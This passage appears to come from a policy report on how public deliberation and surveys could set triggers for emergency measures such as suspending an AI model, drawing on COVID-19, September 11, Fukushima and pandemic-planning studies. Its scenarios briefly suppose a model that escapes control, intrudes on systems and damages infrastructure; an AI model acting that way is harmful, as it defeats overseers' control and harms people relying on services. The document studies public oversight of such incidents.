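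Both samples disliked exemptions for particular groups, including a proposal from some scientists to lift restrictions in the north, where there were few infections. The researchers attribute the opposition to a wish for "unity" and not "division", but the written reasons are more mixed. Of the 600 people whose reasons they counted, 113 objected to the northern option because it would undermine solidarity and 122 because it would be almost impossible to enforce. Participants also volunteered conditions. For example, 90 of the 600 wanted enough protective equipment before contact professions reopened. People running a consultation on emergency AI measures would also need written answers to learn whether those who reject an exemption for hospitals think it unfair or unworkable.

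The researchers designed and ran the consultation and delivered the results in four weeks, from 9 April to 6 May. That is fast, but still too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The researchers acknowledge that people who can't question experts or talk to one another probably form weaker judgements. They suggest that a mini-public choose the options beforehand and turn the results into recommendations afterwards.

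### Choosing measures for a crisis that has not come

In February 2022, as the Omicron wave receded, Dutch researchers used the method to prepare for future waves. In *Stepping into the shoes of the policy maker*, Mouter, Jara and colleagues (2022) asked 2,011 people which measures they would impose in imagined situations. A coloured indicator showed the risk that hospitals would run into trouble, and the risk fell as people added measures. A separate group of 2,958 people only rated how acceptable the same measures were.

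One scenario resembles the AI official's problem, because a new variant was spreading faster abroad but it was unclear how ill it made people. In another, it was autumn and hospitals were already filling up. People chose nearly the same measures in both. Strict advice to work from home had 57% support when the severity was unclear and 55% in the autumn scenario, and face masks had 53% and 50%. Many people were apparently willing to accept moderate measures before they knew how severe the variant was. But the scenarios also differed in season and hospital conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. To do that, an AI study would need two versions of a scenario that differed only in the evidence.

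The two groups ranked the measures similarly, but support depended on which question they were asked. In the scenario with the unclear variant, 28% of one group would have imposed a vaccination pass on people who work with vulnerable patients, while 52% of the other group found one acceptable. Organisers of an AI consultation should therefore ask both whether officials may suspend a model and whether they must.

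The limit also affected the answers. In the most serious scenario, participants could not continue until they had brought the risk below 70%, and 41% closed schools and 56% ordered an evening lockdown. In the group that only rated the measures, 22% found closing schools acceptable and 30% found an evening lockdown acceptable. Having to get below the limit may have made people face a choice that the raters could avoid, or it may have produced support that people didn't really feel. Organisers who make people choose enough AI measures to reach a safety target should therefore also let them say they would prefer to miss it.

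### Turning support into a trigger

Suppose 100 participants judge whether the government may suspend a model. Thirty-eight support suspension based on an unconfirmed report, 71 support it after independent confirmation, and 90 support it after the model has damaged infrastructure.

If the organisers require a two-thirds majority, a scenario needs 67 votes to justify a suspension. The scenario with an unconfirmed report falls short, but the one with a confirmed report passes, so officials may act once a report is confirmed. If the organisers require 80%, the confirmed report falls nine votes short, and officials must wait until infrastructure has been damaged. The choice of majority therefore determines whether officials can order a suspension before the harm, even though the votes are the same.

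Organisers who pick the rule after seeing these numbers are therefore picking the trigger themselves. Someone who wants to protect AI companies could defend 80% as a safeguard against panic, and someone who wants earlier shutdowns could defend two-thirds as the usual standard for serious decisions. Both arguments sound principled, so the only way to stop people from choosing whichever threshold suits them is to publish the rule before anyone votes.

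The published rule should also specify which votes count. In the Dutch consultation of 2020, two options had majority support in the open sample, but only one did in the panel, and that majority was narrow. Support may also differ before and after deliberation. With 100 randomly selected people, a result of 71% has a margin of error of about nine points, so support in the wider population could easily be below two-thirds. Organisers can decide in advance to repeat the vote with a larger sample if a result is that close to the threshold.

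The choice of cases can also change how early officials may act. Suppose the organisers had added a case in which an independent body confirms the report and the company then tries and fails to contain the model. If 82 people supported suspension at that point, even an 80% rule would let officials act before any damage. When support is below the threshold in one case and above it in the next, organisers should look for a realistic case in between. They could start with the written reasons of the 19 people who changed their minds only after the damage.

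### What can distort the answers

A scenario about a named child on a ventilator may win more support than the same facts in a table. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while warnings about existential risk had the least. A shutdown scenario that mentions children could therefore win support for reasons unrelated to the evidence or the measure. Organisers can detect this by giving half the participants a plain version with the same facts. A large gap in support between the two groups shows that the story is affecting the answers, but it doesn't prove that the plain version is fairer, since people may need a concrete picture to understand a number.

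People judge each case partly against the one before, so the order of the scenarios can affect their answers. Someone who has just read about damaged infrastructure may see an unconfirmed report as trivial, or as a warning of worse to come. In 2020, the Dutch researchers shuffled their options for each participant. In an assembly of 100, organisers could give half the members the mildest case first and the other half the gravest. But with only 50 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, so organisers should first test the scenarios on a larger online sample.

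Questions that come before the scenarios can also influence the answers. Before the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated whether AI was an opportunity or a risk and how predictable its consequences were. Asking these questions first lets researchers compare worried and unworried people, but it may also make everyone think about risk. Asking them some days earlier would reduce this effect.

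People also give precise answers to probability questions that they have no good way of answering. One sign is that they respond the same way to a 1% chance of disaster as to a 10% chance. Organisers can test for this by giving each figure to half the sample. A better approach is to let people show their uncertainty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Organisers also need to check the severity labels. In a pilot, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion in losses, but estimates of the damage AI was already causing exceeded that, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion.

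Researchers can also add false precision. Mouter and colleagues concluded from the Dutch choices of 2020 that people valued preventing 100 deaths among those under 70 as much as preventing 168 among those over 70. If the errors in the two underlying estimates are independent, the published figures are compatible with any number from about 90 to about 250 in place of 168. About nine-tenths of the people whose choices produced the estimate also came from the open sample. It would be unwise to write a figure like that into a mandate as the public's considered view.

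A scenario that leaves out the downsides of acting will make a measure look more popular than it is. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, but the question didn't mention experts who opposed it or anything that people might lose. If support drops sharply once a scenario mentions the clinics, the first figure was a poor guide to consent. Scenarios also need to include the downsides of waiting. Yet even when a briefing lists a harm or benefit, people may ignore it. In the 2020 consultation, reducing the number of lasting mental injuries had no detectable effect on people's choices.

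Organisers should deliberately leave out only the details that could help an attacker. Participants need to know that a model escaped, how reliable the evidence is and what might happen next, but not which flaw the model used. However, a company could hide a weak case by claiming that the details which cast doubt on an alarm are too dangerous to share. An independent security specialist should therefore decide what to remove, and the organisers should publish a general description of what is missing. If participants keep writing "it depends how it got out", the removed details probably mattered to the decision. A few participants with security clearance could then judge the full version, and the organisers could report whether their answers differed from everyone else's.

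## Do people keep to judgements they made before a crisis?

Someone who votes in an assembly before a crisis to permit a three-day suspension has to guess what she will accept when a model is out of control and her own clinic has lost its records. She may return to her old opinion within months because she has forgotten the briefing. Fear or direct experience may also change her mind, in which case she could be making a mistake or responding to facts the assembly never had. So a survey that finds people changing their minds doesn't show that their later opinions are worse.

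Most researchers start asking questions only after a crisis has begun. The most useful studies are the few that happened to question the same people beforehand.

### What a stable total can hide

In the earlier voting example, 71 of 100 participants supported suspending a model after independent confirmation of the danger. Suppose organisers ask the same people again during a real incident, and 62 support it.

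| | Support it during the incident | Oppose it during the incident | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported it before | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| Opposed it before | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Total during | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Support fell from 71 people to 62, but 31 people changed their minds. Twenty withdrew their support and 11 newly gave it. The totals alone don't show how many people switched, because the same fall could have come from anywhere between 9 and 67 people switching. The net change also matters here, since 62 votes no longer satisfy a two-thirds rule.

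Some of the switching may be random, because people misread questions or have no firm view and answer differently on different days. If everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the opposite answer with probability e, a person's two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If e is 10%, about 18 people in 100 will seem to have changed their minds although nobody has. Chance could also explain the net fall. If each of the 31 switchers was equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11 would occur about 15% of the time.

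Organisers can ask the same questions twice before any crisis, a few weeks apart, to measure how often people ordinarily change their answers. They can then compare that rate with the rate during an incident.

### How long opinions formed in deliberation last

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing five areas of national policy, in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues compared them with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions without attending (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Participants rated 47 proposals before the weekend and at the end of it. The researchers took the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats and combined the ratings into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They asked the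 questions again ten months later.

| Participants' average score | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants' average position on immigration moved more than a point to the left over the weekend, but less than a third of that shift remained ten months later. They also moved most of the way back on the economy and foreign policy. Health care was the only issue on which they stayed roughly where they were at the end of the weekend. The lasting effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group over the whole period.

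Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines deliberative polls as a form of consultation, because the polls are meant to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, and memories naturally fade once people return to their usual friends and media. This is a good defence if a government acts on the results soon afterwards, but it is weaker for an emergency mandate, which may go unused for years. By the time an official invokes the mandate, many of the people who wrote it may no longer hold the views it records.

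But a participant who has forgotten why she wanted an exemption for hospitals has not learned anything that counts against the exemption. So the Dallas results are a reason to doubt that an old mandate describes current opinion, but not that the participants judged well when they made it.

By the follow-up in July 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic had become a national emergency and a bitter presidential campaign was under way. The participants had not deliberated about pandemics during their weekend together, and when the researchers later asked about the federal government's response to COVID-19, participants judged it much as control-group members with similar politics did. Deliberating about immigration or taxes apparently made little difference to how people judged an emergency they had never discussed.

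It is hard to say whether opinions about emergency AI measures would last longer. The researchers had picked the most partisan proposals, and a year of campaigning probably pulled people back towards their parties' positions. Shutting down an AI model is not yet such a familiar party issue, but most people know less about AI than about immigration and may forget a briefing on it faster.

Participants' interest in politics lasted better than their opinions. A year after the weekend, 91% of them intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group. They also favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by four. The weekend doesn't explain the whole difference, because the control group was slightly more conservative at the start and included more people with no education beyond high school. But the researchers still found effects after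 adjusting for such differences. They attribute these effects to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. If members of an AI assembly stay similarly engaged, organisers may find it easier to reconvene them in a crisis, even if they need a new briefing.

### Threat and civil liberties

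Studies of terrorism and disease suggest that people accept more coercion when they feel threatened. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) report that Americans surveyed shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 supported civil liberties less if they felt more threatened. The effect depended on trust in government, and people with little trust were less willing to give up liberties for security.

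Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 84% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, yet a majority were unwilling to give up civil liberties for greater security. The National Academies, by contrast, say that Americans after the attacks seemed willing to sacrifice some privacy in a national emergency. Support for "civil liberties" can depend a great deal on which liberty the pollster names, and support for "shutting down AI" can likewise depend on the measure.

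The researchers went on to interview a panel in three rounds between 2001 and 2004, which Davis and Silver describe in *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*. The first round came after the September 11 attacks, so the panel can't show what the same people thought before them. The parallel with AI is also loose, because the attackers were human and many of the disputed measures, such as surveillance, restricted ordinary people rather than companies.

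The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test more directly whether worry changes opinions. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues gathered about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries, starting in March 2020. One method used weekly changes in local COVID-19 deaths, which made people more worried in some places and weeks than in others. They estimated that raising worry by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) increased the share of people willing to sacrifice their own rights by 10.5 percentage points.

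In a separate survey of about 13,000 people, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the respondents outside China how quickly an epidemic can grow and overwhelm hospitals. The worry this caused raised willingness to sacrifice rights by 16 points. Respondents also said how many lives a policy would need to save, out of every 100 the virus would otherwise take, before they would support it. Without the extra information, the average answer was 49 lives for letting the government track infected people through their phones, and 55 for tracking everyone. The information lowered these figures by about 11 and 14.

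These answers closely resemble the thresholds that an assembly would write into a mandate, and a few screens of information moved them by a fifth or more. The screens corrected people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, but they also included photographs of overwhelmed hospitals, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from understanding the danger and how much from the pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fear made people's judgement worse.

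Alsan and colleagues also had no answers from before the pandemic. They found that willingness to give up rights varied with worry during the crisis, but they could not measure how many people abandoned a judgement they had made before it. An AI emergency would also affect most people differently. Lockdowns restricted their own freedom of movement, whereas suspending a model restricts a company and deprives its users of a service. People may agree to that more readily, unless they use the model themselves.

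Distrust may reduce frightened people's support for emergency measures less than the American results suggest. In European research on the first wave of the pandemic, summarised in The Loop's *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, fearful people who strongly distrusted their government were as likely to accept phone surveillance and army-controlled curfews as those who trusted it most. A minister whom few people trust might still win support for a drastic order during a frightening AI incident. So organisers can't rely on public scepticism to keep officials within a mandate's limits.

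### A panel that began before the pandemic

Researchers in Spain happened to survey a panel of people in January 2020, just before the pandemic reached Europe. *Pandemics meet democracy* (Amat, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) uses eight rounds of this online survey, the last in January 2024, to track how individuals' views changed. By March 2020, during the first lockdown, support for basing policy on technical expertise rather than ideology had risen by 10%, or a quarter of a standard deviation. It was still well above its original level four years later. The share who ranked competence as a politician's most important quality rose by about seven percentage points, while the share who put honesty first fell by about ten.

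Willingness to limit freedom followed a different course. In March 2020 the researchers began asking whether the government should take drastic measures against a threat, even at the expense of individual liberty. They randomly assigned each respondent a question about the coronavirus, climate change or international terrorism. Agreement was more than two points higher for the coronavirus than for the other threats, but fell quickly after the first lockdown ended. The researchers had not asked this question in January, so the survey did not measure how far agreement had risen from its level before the crisis.

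Other evidence on how deep such changes go is mixed. *Existential insecurity and deference to authority* compared surveys from eight countries before and after March 2020 and found that support for political and technocratic authority rose above its long-term level. But PoliSciData's *Why COVID Didn't Change Britons' Views on Government* summarises a study that followed individuals in the United Kingdom over time and found their beliefs about the role of government unchanged. A crisis may change who people want to make decisions without changing how much they think the state should do.

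This most directly affects the choice of certifier for an AI mandate. Members of an assembly that chose a minister in calm times might prefer a panel of engineers after a serious incident, and the Spanish results suggest that this preference could last for years. Their views on how much freedom to give up might return to normal much sooner.

### After a nuclear accident

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 is a closer parallel in that it was an accident involving a technology. Siegrist and Visschers (2013, *Acceptance of nuclear power*) surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in the autumn of 2010, immediately after the accident and half a year later. They found that the accident had harmed acceptance of nuclear power. Visschers and Siegrist (2013, *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*) surveyed 790 people five months before the accident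 and directly after it. They also measured trust and perceived risks and benefits, any of which might explain a change of opinion.

Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) compared the answers of 561 people about 15 months before the Fukushima accident and 20 months after it. They found that people turned against nuclear power mainly because their views of its benefits had changed, rather than because they had come to see it as more dangerous. People may have learned from the public debate that other sources of electricity could replace nuclear power. They may also have turned against it for other reasons and then played down its benefits to match.

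Similarly, people might decide after an AI incident that they need the model less than they had thought. In the earlier calculation of when a suspension is worthwhile, halving the harm from the suspension would lower the threshold probability from 4% to 2%, even if people thought the disaster no more likely or severe than before.

The Swiss respondents lived thousands of miles from Fukushima and were judging a long-term energy policy. They were more like people who read about an AI incident abroad and have time to reconsider than people who must accept an emergency order the same night.

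### What calm people fail to foresee

People who are calm, or "cold", underestimate how much fear, pain or hunger will change their choices. People who are feeling one of these, or "hot", underestimate how differently they will choose once it passes. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein calls these errors *hot-cold empathy gaps*.

Organisers can't find out whether an assembly's members would keep to their decision when frightened just by asking them, because people are bad at this kind of prediction. More vivid scenarios might bring members closer to what they would feel in a crisis, but they can also distort the answers. Organisers could have the same members judge each clause after a plain account of a crisis and, on another day, after a vivid one. If the same people support a clause both times, that is at least weak evidence that they would still support it under pressure.

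Doctors face a similar problem with advance directives, in which people record the treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide for themselves. Someone may refuse a ventilator while healthy and then want one when struggling to breathe. Panic could explain the change, but the person may also have discovered that life with the illness is better than they had imagined. Researchers have to ask the same patients repeatedly to find out how stable such preferences are.

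If a patient can still make decisions, his present wish prevails over his advance directive, which applies only when he can't decide. Doctors therefore don't usually have to decide whether he judged better when healthy or when sick. A mandate can work in much the same way, standing in for the public's judgement only until people can judge the actual case. The comparison is imperfect because a mandate, unlike a directive, mainly binds people other than those who gave it.

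### Is the later judgement a mistake?

In a simple model used by Alsan and colleagues, a person accepts a restriction when the risk she perceives is greater than the risk she will tolerate. Suppose that during the assembly a participant puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and would accept a suspension only above 4%, so she votes no. During an incident, she says yes. If investigators have found new evidence and she now puts the chance at 10%, she has applied her old standard to new facts. If she still puts it at 1% but will now tolerate only 0.5%, her standard has changed. A yes-or-no survey would record the same switch in both cases, and the researchers did not try to separate the two explanations in their own data.

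A mandate with well-written trigger conditions allows for new evidence. Someone who opposes suspension when a report is unconfirmed and supports it once the report is confirmed has not changed her mind. People abandon their earlier judgement only if they judge the same evidence and the same measure differently during a crisis. To detect this, organisers should ask participants how likely they think the disaster is and how likely it would have to be to justify the measure, and repeat both questions during an incident.

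Those who think judgements made in calm times should be binding can argue that fear changes people's standards for no good reason, or makes a danger seem likelier than the evidence suggests. The Spanish survey gives this argument some support, because in March 2020 people were also unusually willing to limit freedom to fight terrorism and climate change. They had learned nothing new about terrorism from the virus, so general alarm is a more plausible explanation than new information.

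The case for the later judgement is that some knowledge comes only with experience. An assembly can hear that clinics will go back to paper records, but the patients will find out how this affects their treatment. Experience doesn't always make people more willing to accept coercion. Alsan and colleagues found that South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans to sacrifice their rights.

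Researchers could test these explanations by giving the evidence from an incident to a new group of people who are in no danger. If the new group agrees with the people living through the incident, the facts probably caused the change. If it agrees with the original assembly, the cause could be either fear or first-hand knowledge, and the reasons people give would help show which. A patient who reports that her clinic lost her prescriptions gives the assembly something to consider, unlike one who says only that the news is terrifying.

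It would also help to ask people again once the danger has passed. If they say they would make the same choice with the same evidence, this supports the judgement they made during the crisis, while regret supports the one they made before it. A fall in support does not by itself show regret. Spaniards became less willing to limit freedom as the pandemic eased, which Amat and colleagues interpret as people adjusting to circumstances. One would expect this change if people's standards had stayed the same while the risk fell.

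None of these studies asked people in advance which emergency measures they would accept and then asked them again when the emergency came. There is good evidence that threat makes people more willing to accept coercion, but much weaker evidence on whether this is a mistake. While that is uncertain, it seems sensible to keep to the calm standard for the first few days and let the certifier supply the new facts. Organisers should also consider which way people changed their minds. In the example of 100 people, 11 newly supported suspension, which is the direction fear usually pushes people. Organisers should look especially hard at the reasons of the 20 who withdrew their support, because they moved in the opposite direction. Some may be afraid of losing a service, but others may have learned of a harm from the suspension that the assembly missed.

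## Were earlier public deliberations used when the emergency came?

Even if people still hold the judgement they reached in an assembly, it matters only if officials use it in the emergency. Nobody has yet tested this with an AI mandate. The closest precedent is pandemic planning. In the 15 years before COVID-19, American health agencies and universities asked groups of people who should get scarce vaccines or ventilators, and which restrictions on daily life they would accept. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) counts 18 such exercises. More than half were about sharing out scarce medical resources, and about a quarter about social distancing.

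A deliberation can shape a crisis decision only if officials write its conclusions into a plan, put the plan into effect and then follow it. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the conclusions would shape the decision only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

### What organisers asked before 2020

In 2005 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, and other organisations asked who should be vaccinated first if vaccine ran short in a flu pandemic. About 300 people took part, according to the Public Engagement Pilot Project on Pandemic Influenza's *Citizen Voices on Pandemic Flu Choices* (2005). In Atlanta, 101 residents spent a Saturday learning about influenza, discussing an ethical dilemma and weighing five possible goals. About 50 consultants and representatives of interested organisations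 met twice, and residents of three other states then commented on the results.

The Atlanta participants, who had three dots each to vote with, gave 133 to limiting the effects on society, 104 to saving those most at risk, and a total of 51 to the other three goals, which were vaccinating the young first, holding a lottery, and first come, first served. The gap between the top two goals was much wider when people ranked the goals individually at the end of the day, with 65 putting society first and 11 putting those at risk first. Many had probably split their dots because they cared about both goals, and some may have been swayed by seeing the group's result before they ranked. An official who saw only one of these counts could badly misjudge how strongly people felt.

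The project's final statement put keeping society functioning first, but with as few doses as possible, so that the rest could go to people at high risk. It also allowed officials to redefine the high-risk groups if the real disease turned out to threaten different people, so they could respond to new facts without reopening the argument about values.

The Keystone Center's *The Public Engagement Project on Community Control Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (2007) describes a 2006 project in which the CDC asked 259 people in four parts of the country about social distancing. The proposed package included closing schools, cancelling large gatherings, changing work schedules and asking sick people and their households to stay at home. Participants supported the package, though they found closing schools and keeping healthy contacts at home harder to accept. They also made 13 recommendations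 for softening the effects, and often said that people would need job security and income protection to comply.

*Public Engagement Project on Medical Service Prioritization During an Influenza Pandemic* (2009) describes four day-long forums in which the local health department, Public Health - Seattle & King County, asked 153 participants how hospitals should ration life-saving care. They sorted 27 opinions by importance, discussed hypothetical cases and answered the same survey before and after. By the end, 85% of the residents and 96% of the people from interested organisations thought hospitals should consider a patient's chance of survival. Participants widely rejected random selection, first come, first served, and ability to pay. They struggled with withdrawing life-saving care from someone already receiving it, even to save more lives, and most thought the patient or family should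 decide.

Researchers in Maryland found similar unease about ventilators. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums that the researchers held with 324 people between 2012 and 2014. They kept health and disaster workers in separate forums so that lay participants would not defer to them. Both groups favoured patients who were likely to survive, but did not want survival to be the only consideration. Both groups' views differed most from earlier expert recommendations on moving a ventilator from one patient to another. Lay participants doubted that this was moral, especially if the first patient was not getting worse, while professionals worried about distress and legal trouble.

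The Seattle and Maryland organisers recruited participants through advertisements, flyers and community groups rather than by lot, so their results are weaker evidence of what the wider public would accept than those of a true mini-public. In Seattle, 39% of the residents who took part had household incomes of $15,000 or less, possibly because the organisers paid participants $100 for the day. Bulling and DeKraai note in *Evaluation of a Multistate Public Engagement Project on Pandemic Influenza* (2014) that payment can also bring in people who have no personal or professional interest in the subject.

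### From the forum to the official plan

The federal government's first guidance on vaccine priorities, issued in November 2005, followed the experts more than the public and put reducing deaths and hospitalisations first. After objections, the health and homeland security departments consulted again. Participants rated ten goals on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 6.5 to vaccinating people essential to the pandemic response and 4.7 to vaccinating those at highest risk of severe illness or death. The final guidance of July 2008 moved towards the public's view by giving more weight to critical occupations. The health secretary, Mike Leavitt, called it the result of a "deliberative democratic process".

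This is good evidence that deliberation influenced a plan, because officials changed their position after the public and the experts disagreed. But by then the Department of Homeland Security, which works to keep essential services running, had joined the process, and it may have favoured critical occupations for its own reasons.

The CDC also cited the social distancing results in its planning guidance, while warning that people might react differently in a real pandemic. It did not adopt the 13 recommendations, which it said were a matter for local communities. The agency therefore used the public's support for the measures but left others to meet the conditions attached to that support. Agreeing to stay at home with a protected income does not imply agreeing to do so without pay. Officials could treat an AI mandate the same way, using its permission to suspend a model but leaving others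 to find a backup for the clinics that rely on it.

*Too Many Patients* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018) sets out the Maryland team's framework for allocating ventilators in disasters where an executive order has been issued to ration scarce resources. Seattle's health department presented its findings to a national committee of the Institute of Medicine, which referred to the project in its 2009 guidance on crisis care. The reference indicates that the committee knew of the project, but not that residents' views changed the guidance.

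### The flu pandemic of 2009

The H1N1 flu pandemic began in the spring of 2009, while the Seattle forums were still under way. Local officials referred to the findings when deciding how to use medical resources. They were glad to learn that their plans for distributing scarce vaccine matched the public's preferences, but because the two already agreed, the episode doesn't prove that the forums changed anything.

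Minnesota is a better example of deliberation shaping a crisis decision. The state had held two large forums and nine smaller meetings on how to ration vaccines and other health resources fairly. Most participants accepted rationing by age in some circumstances, but no single scheme won a majority. When H1N1 arrived, the public's input helped shape the state's guidance on removing barriers to fair access. The effect was modest and limited to one part of the response, but the input did more than confirm what officials already planned.

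The CDC meanwhile consulted 1,095 people in August and September 2009 on how intensively to prepare for mass vaccination. At the public meetings, 52% of participants preferred a moderate effort, while 57% of the representatives of interested organisations wanted to go "full throttle". The agency had already sent its guidance to state and local health departments in July and August, and there is no evidence that it used the public's advice. A much smaller, earlier consultation in Minnesota had more influence.

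Minnesota and Seattle also had two advantages that an AI mandate may lack. The emergency came within months of the deliberations, so many of the same officials were probably still in their jobs, and it involved influenza, the disease people had discussed. COVID-19 came more than a decade later and was a different disease.

### What happened to the plans in COVID-19

For *Behind the Scenes* (2024), Riggan, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed people who had led or closely followed work on rationing plans in 34 states. Twenty-four of the states had at least a draft before 2020. Seventeen of these revised and adopted their plans in response to the pandemic, two revised theirs without adopting them, and five apparently made no changes. Of the ten states with no earlier plan, six wrote and adopted one, three wrote one but never adopted it, and one only discussed it.

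So most existing plans were used. But a plan can be used even if the public's views had little effect on it, and because the interviews were anonymous, they can't be used to link Seattle's or Maryland's results to a particular decision. It is unclear whether officials there, or at the CDC, consulted the earlier deliberations during 2020 or 2021.

A decision can resemble what the public wanted without having been influenced by it. In December 2020 the CDC's advisory committee recommended giving the first COVID-19 vaccines to health workers and residents of long-term care homes. This is much like the split between people who keep society running and people at high risk that most of the Atlanta participants had favoured in a show of hands 15 years earlier. But the committee could easily have reached its recommendation by considering who was exposed to the virus and who was dying.

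As part of social distancing, many states ordered even healthy people to stay at home. The participants in 2006 had mainly considered voluntary quarantine for sick people and those who lived with them, so their support doesn't show that they would have accepted a general stay-at-home order.

The law also limited how far officials could follow the public's preferences. Some rationing plans drew complaints of bias against disabled or older people, and the federal Office for Civil Rights worked with at least five states to revise rules that conflicted with antidiscrimination law. In 2009, people at one of the Seattle forums had warned that judging patients by their chance of survival could also discriminate against groups who recover less often because they receive worse care. But the report's summary describes broad agreement on using survival as a criterion, and the warning appears only on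 a later page.

### Why officials may not use a result

If officials don't use the public's judgement in a crisis, there are several possible reasons, each of which would leave different evidence behind.

| Reason | What investigators might find |
|---|---|
| The foreseen situation did not arise | Records of shortages that never became severe enough for rationing |
| The plan had no legal force | Officials who knew the plan but had no duty to follow it |
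| Staff had changed | Former employees who remember the deliberation and successors who don't |
| Decision-makers did not know the result | Briefings for leaders that omit it |
| Leaders preferred discretion | Leaders who saw a plan and declined to adopt it |

An unused framework has not failed if the situation it was written for never arose. A hospital that always had enough ventilators had no reason to ration them, and the Maryland framework was meant to be used only after an executive order. But if a governor avoids signing an order because rationing is unpopular, doctors may face a shortage without the rules written for it.

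*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pandemic* reviews the guidelines of 26 states. Half the states reported involving the community in drafting their guidelines. None of the guidelines mentioned legislation to enforce their use, and none explicitly discussed how the state would check whether they worked in practice.

It is harder to tell whether staff turnover mattered. The CDC's projects left no permanent body to look after the results, which made them more likely to be forgotten. Interviews by Riggan and colleagues also suggest that continuity helps. Groups set up before the pandemic could call on existing relationships with advocacy organisations and minority communities, but some groups assembled in a hurry in 2020 had no such contacts. One interviewee, asked how the plan represented these communities, admitted that it didn't.

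Planners had several chances to learn about the earlier deliberations. The Institute of Medicine's *Engaging the Public in Critical Disaster Planning and Decision Making* (2013) includes case studies from Seattle, Michigan and Harris County, Texas. The Texas project, described in Harris County Public Health and Environmental Services' *The Harris County Public Engagement Project on Pandemic Influenza* (2011), also asked about the hard choices that shortages would force. After the Maryland-style meetings run by the mediation group RESOLVE, described in *Community Perspectives on Allocating Scarce Medical Resources*, state officials received the results to consider alongside expert advice. But emergency planners can know about a result that never reaches the governor. Slow publication can also limit how widely a result is known. Schoch-Spana and colleagues repeated the Maryland method with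 30 people in Central Texas in March 2018 but did not publish the findings until 30 March 2020, after the pandemic had arrived.

In 2020, some states borrowed plans from New York, Minnesota or Pittsburgh. One interviewee described a committee that adopted a Minnesota document with some changes. If that document reflected Minnesota's public meetings, the views of Minnesotans helped set the rules for people who had never been asked and might have had different priorities. In Seattle, 70% of Hispanic participants considered children "very much a priority", compared with 27% of other participants, and participants in Central Texas emphasized family more than those in Maryland did.

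The clearest finding from the interviews is that some leaders did not want a plan. One person said that requests for one were "completely ignored". In another state, a group wrote a protocol and the legislators rejected it. Leaders may have thought the plans were bad, feared the blame for rationing or wanted to keep their options open, and it isn't always clear from the interviews which. A consultation may have made such leaders more reluctant, since ignoring a plan is more embarrassing when the public helped write it.

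Officials can also keep their discretion by writing vague plans. King County's pandemic plan has an appendix called *Threshold Determinants for the Use of Social Distancing Measures*, which lists things to consider, such as the number of flu cases and how fast it is growing. An entry like "rate of increase" becomes a trigger condition only when someone adds a number, and without one, nobody can say whether officials followed the plan or ignored it.

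### What so few cases can establish

To tell whether deliberation changed a crisis decision, researchers would need to know what officials would have done without it. They have no such comparison for the pandemic projects. The agencies that consulted the public may already have been better organised or more open to criticism, and that could explain a good response in 2020, rather than anything people said in a forum.

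The figures on state plans establish little. Of the 24 states with an earlier plan or draft, 17 (71%) revised and adopted it during the pandemic, while 6 of the 10 without one (60%) wrote and adopted a new plan. With so few states, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to interpret, because some of the five states that left their plans alone may have had usable ones. The figures don't show whether consulting the public made a difference, since a state could have an earlier plan without having consulted the public about it.

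The best evidence that a deliberation was used comes from cases where officials stated a position before hearing from the public and then changed it, as they did over vaccine priorities between 2005 and 2008. Organisers of an AI consultation could create this evidence by asking officials to record their preferred triggers for emergency measures beforehand. Someone other than the organisers should then judge what changed, because most accounts of the pandemic projects were written by the people who ran them, who had reasons to see their work as influential.

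### How far the comparison extends to AI

Some of the hurried groups of 2020 had only days or weeks to write a rationing plan before an expected surge of patients. The Hugging Face intrusion was faster still, taking about two days. Officials facing a similar incident would not have time to revise a ten-year-old mandate and adopt it, as 17 states did with their rationing plans, so they would have to use it as it stood or do without it.

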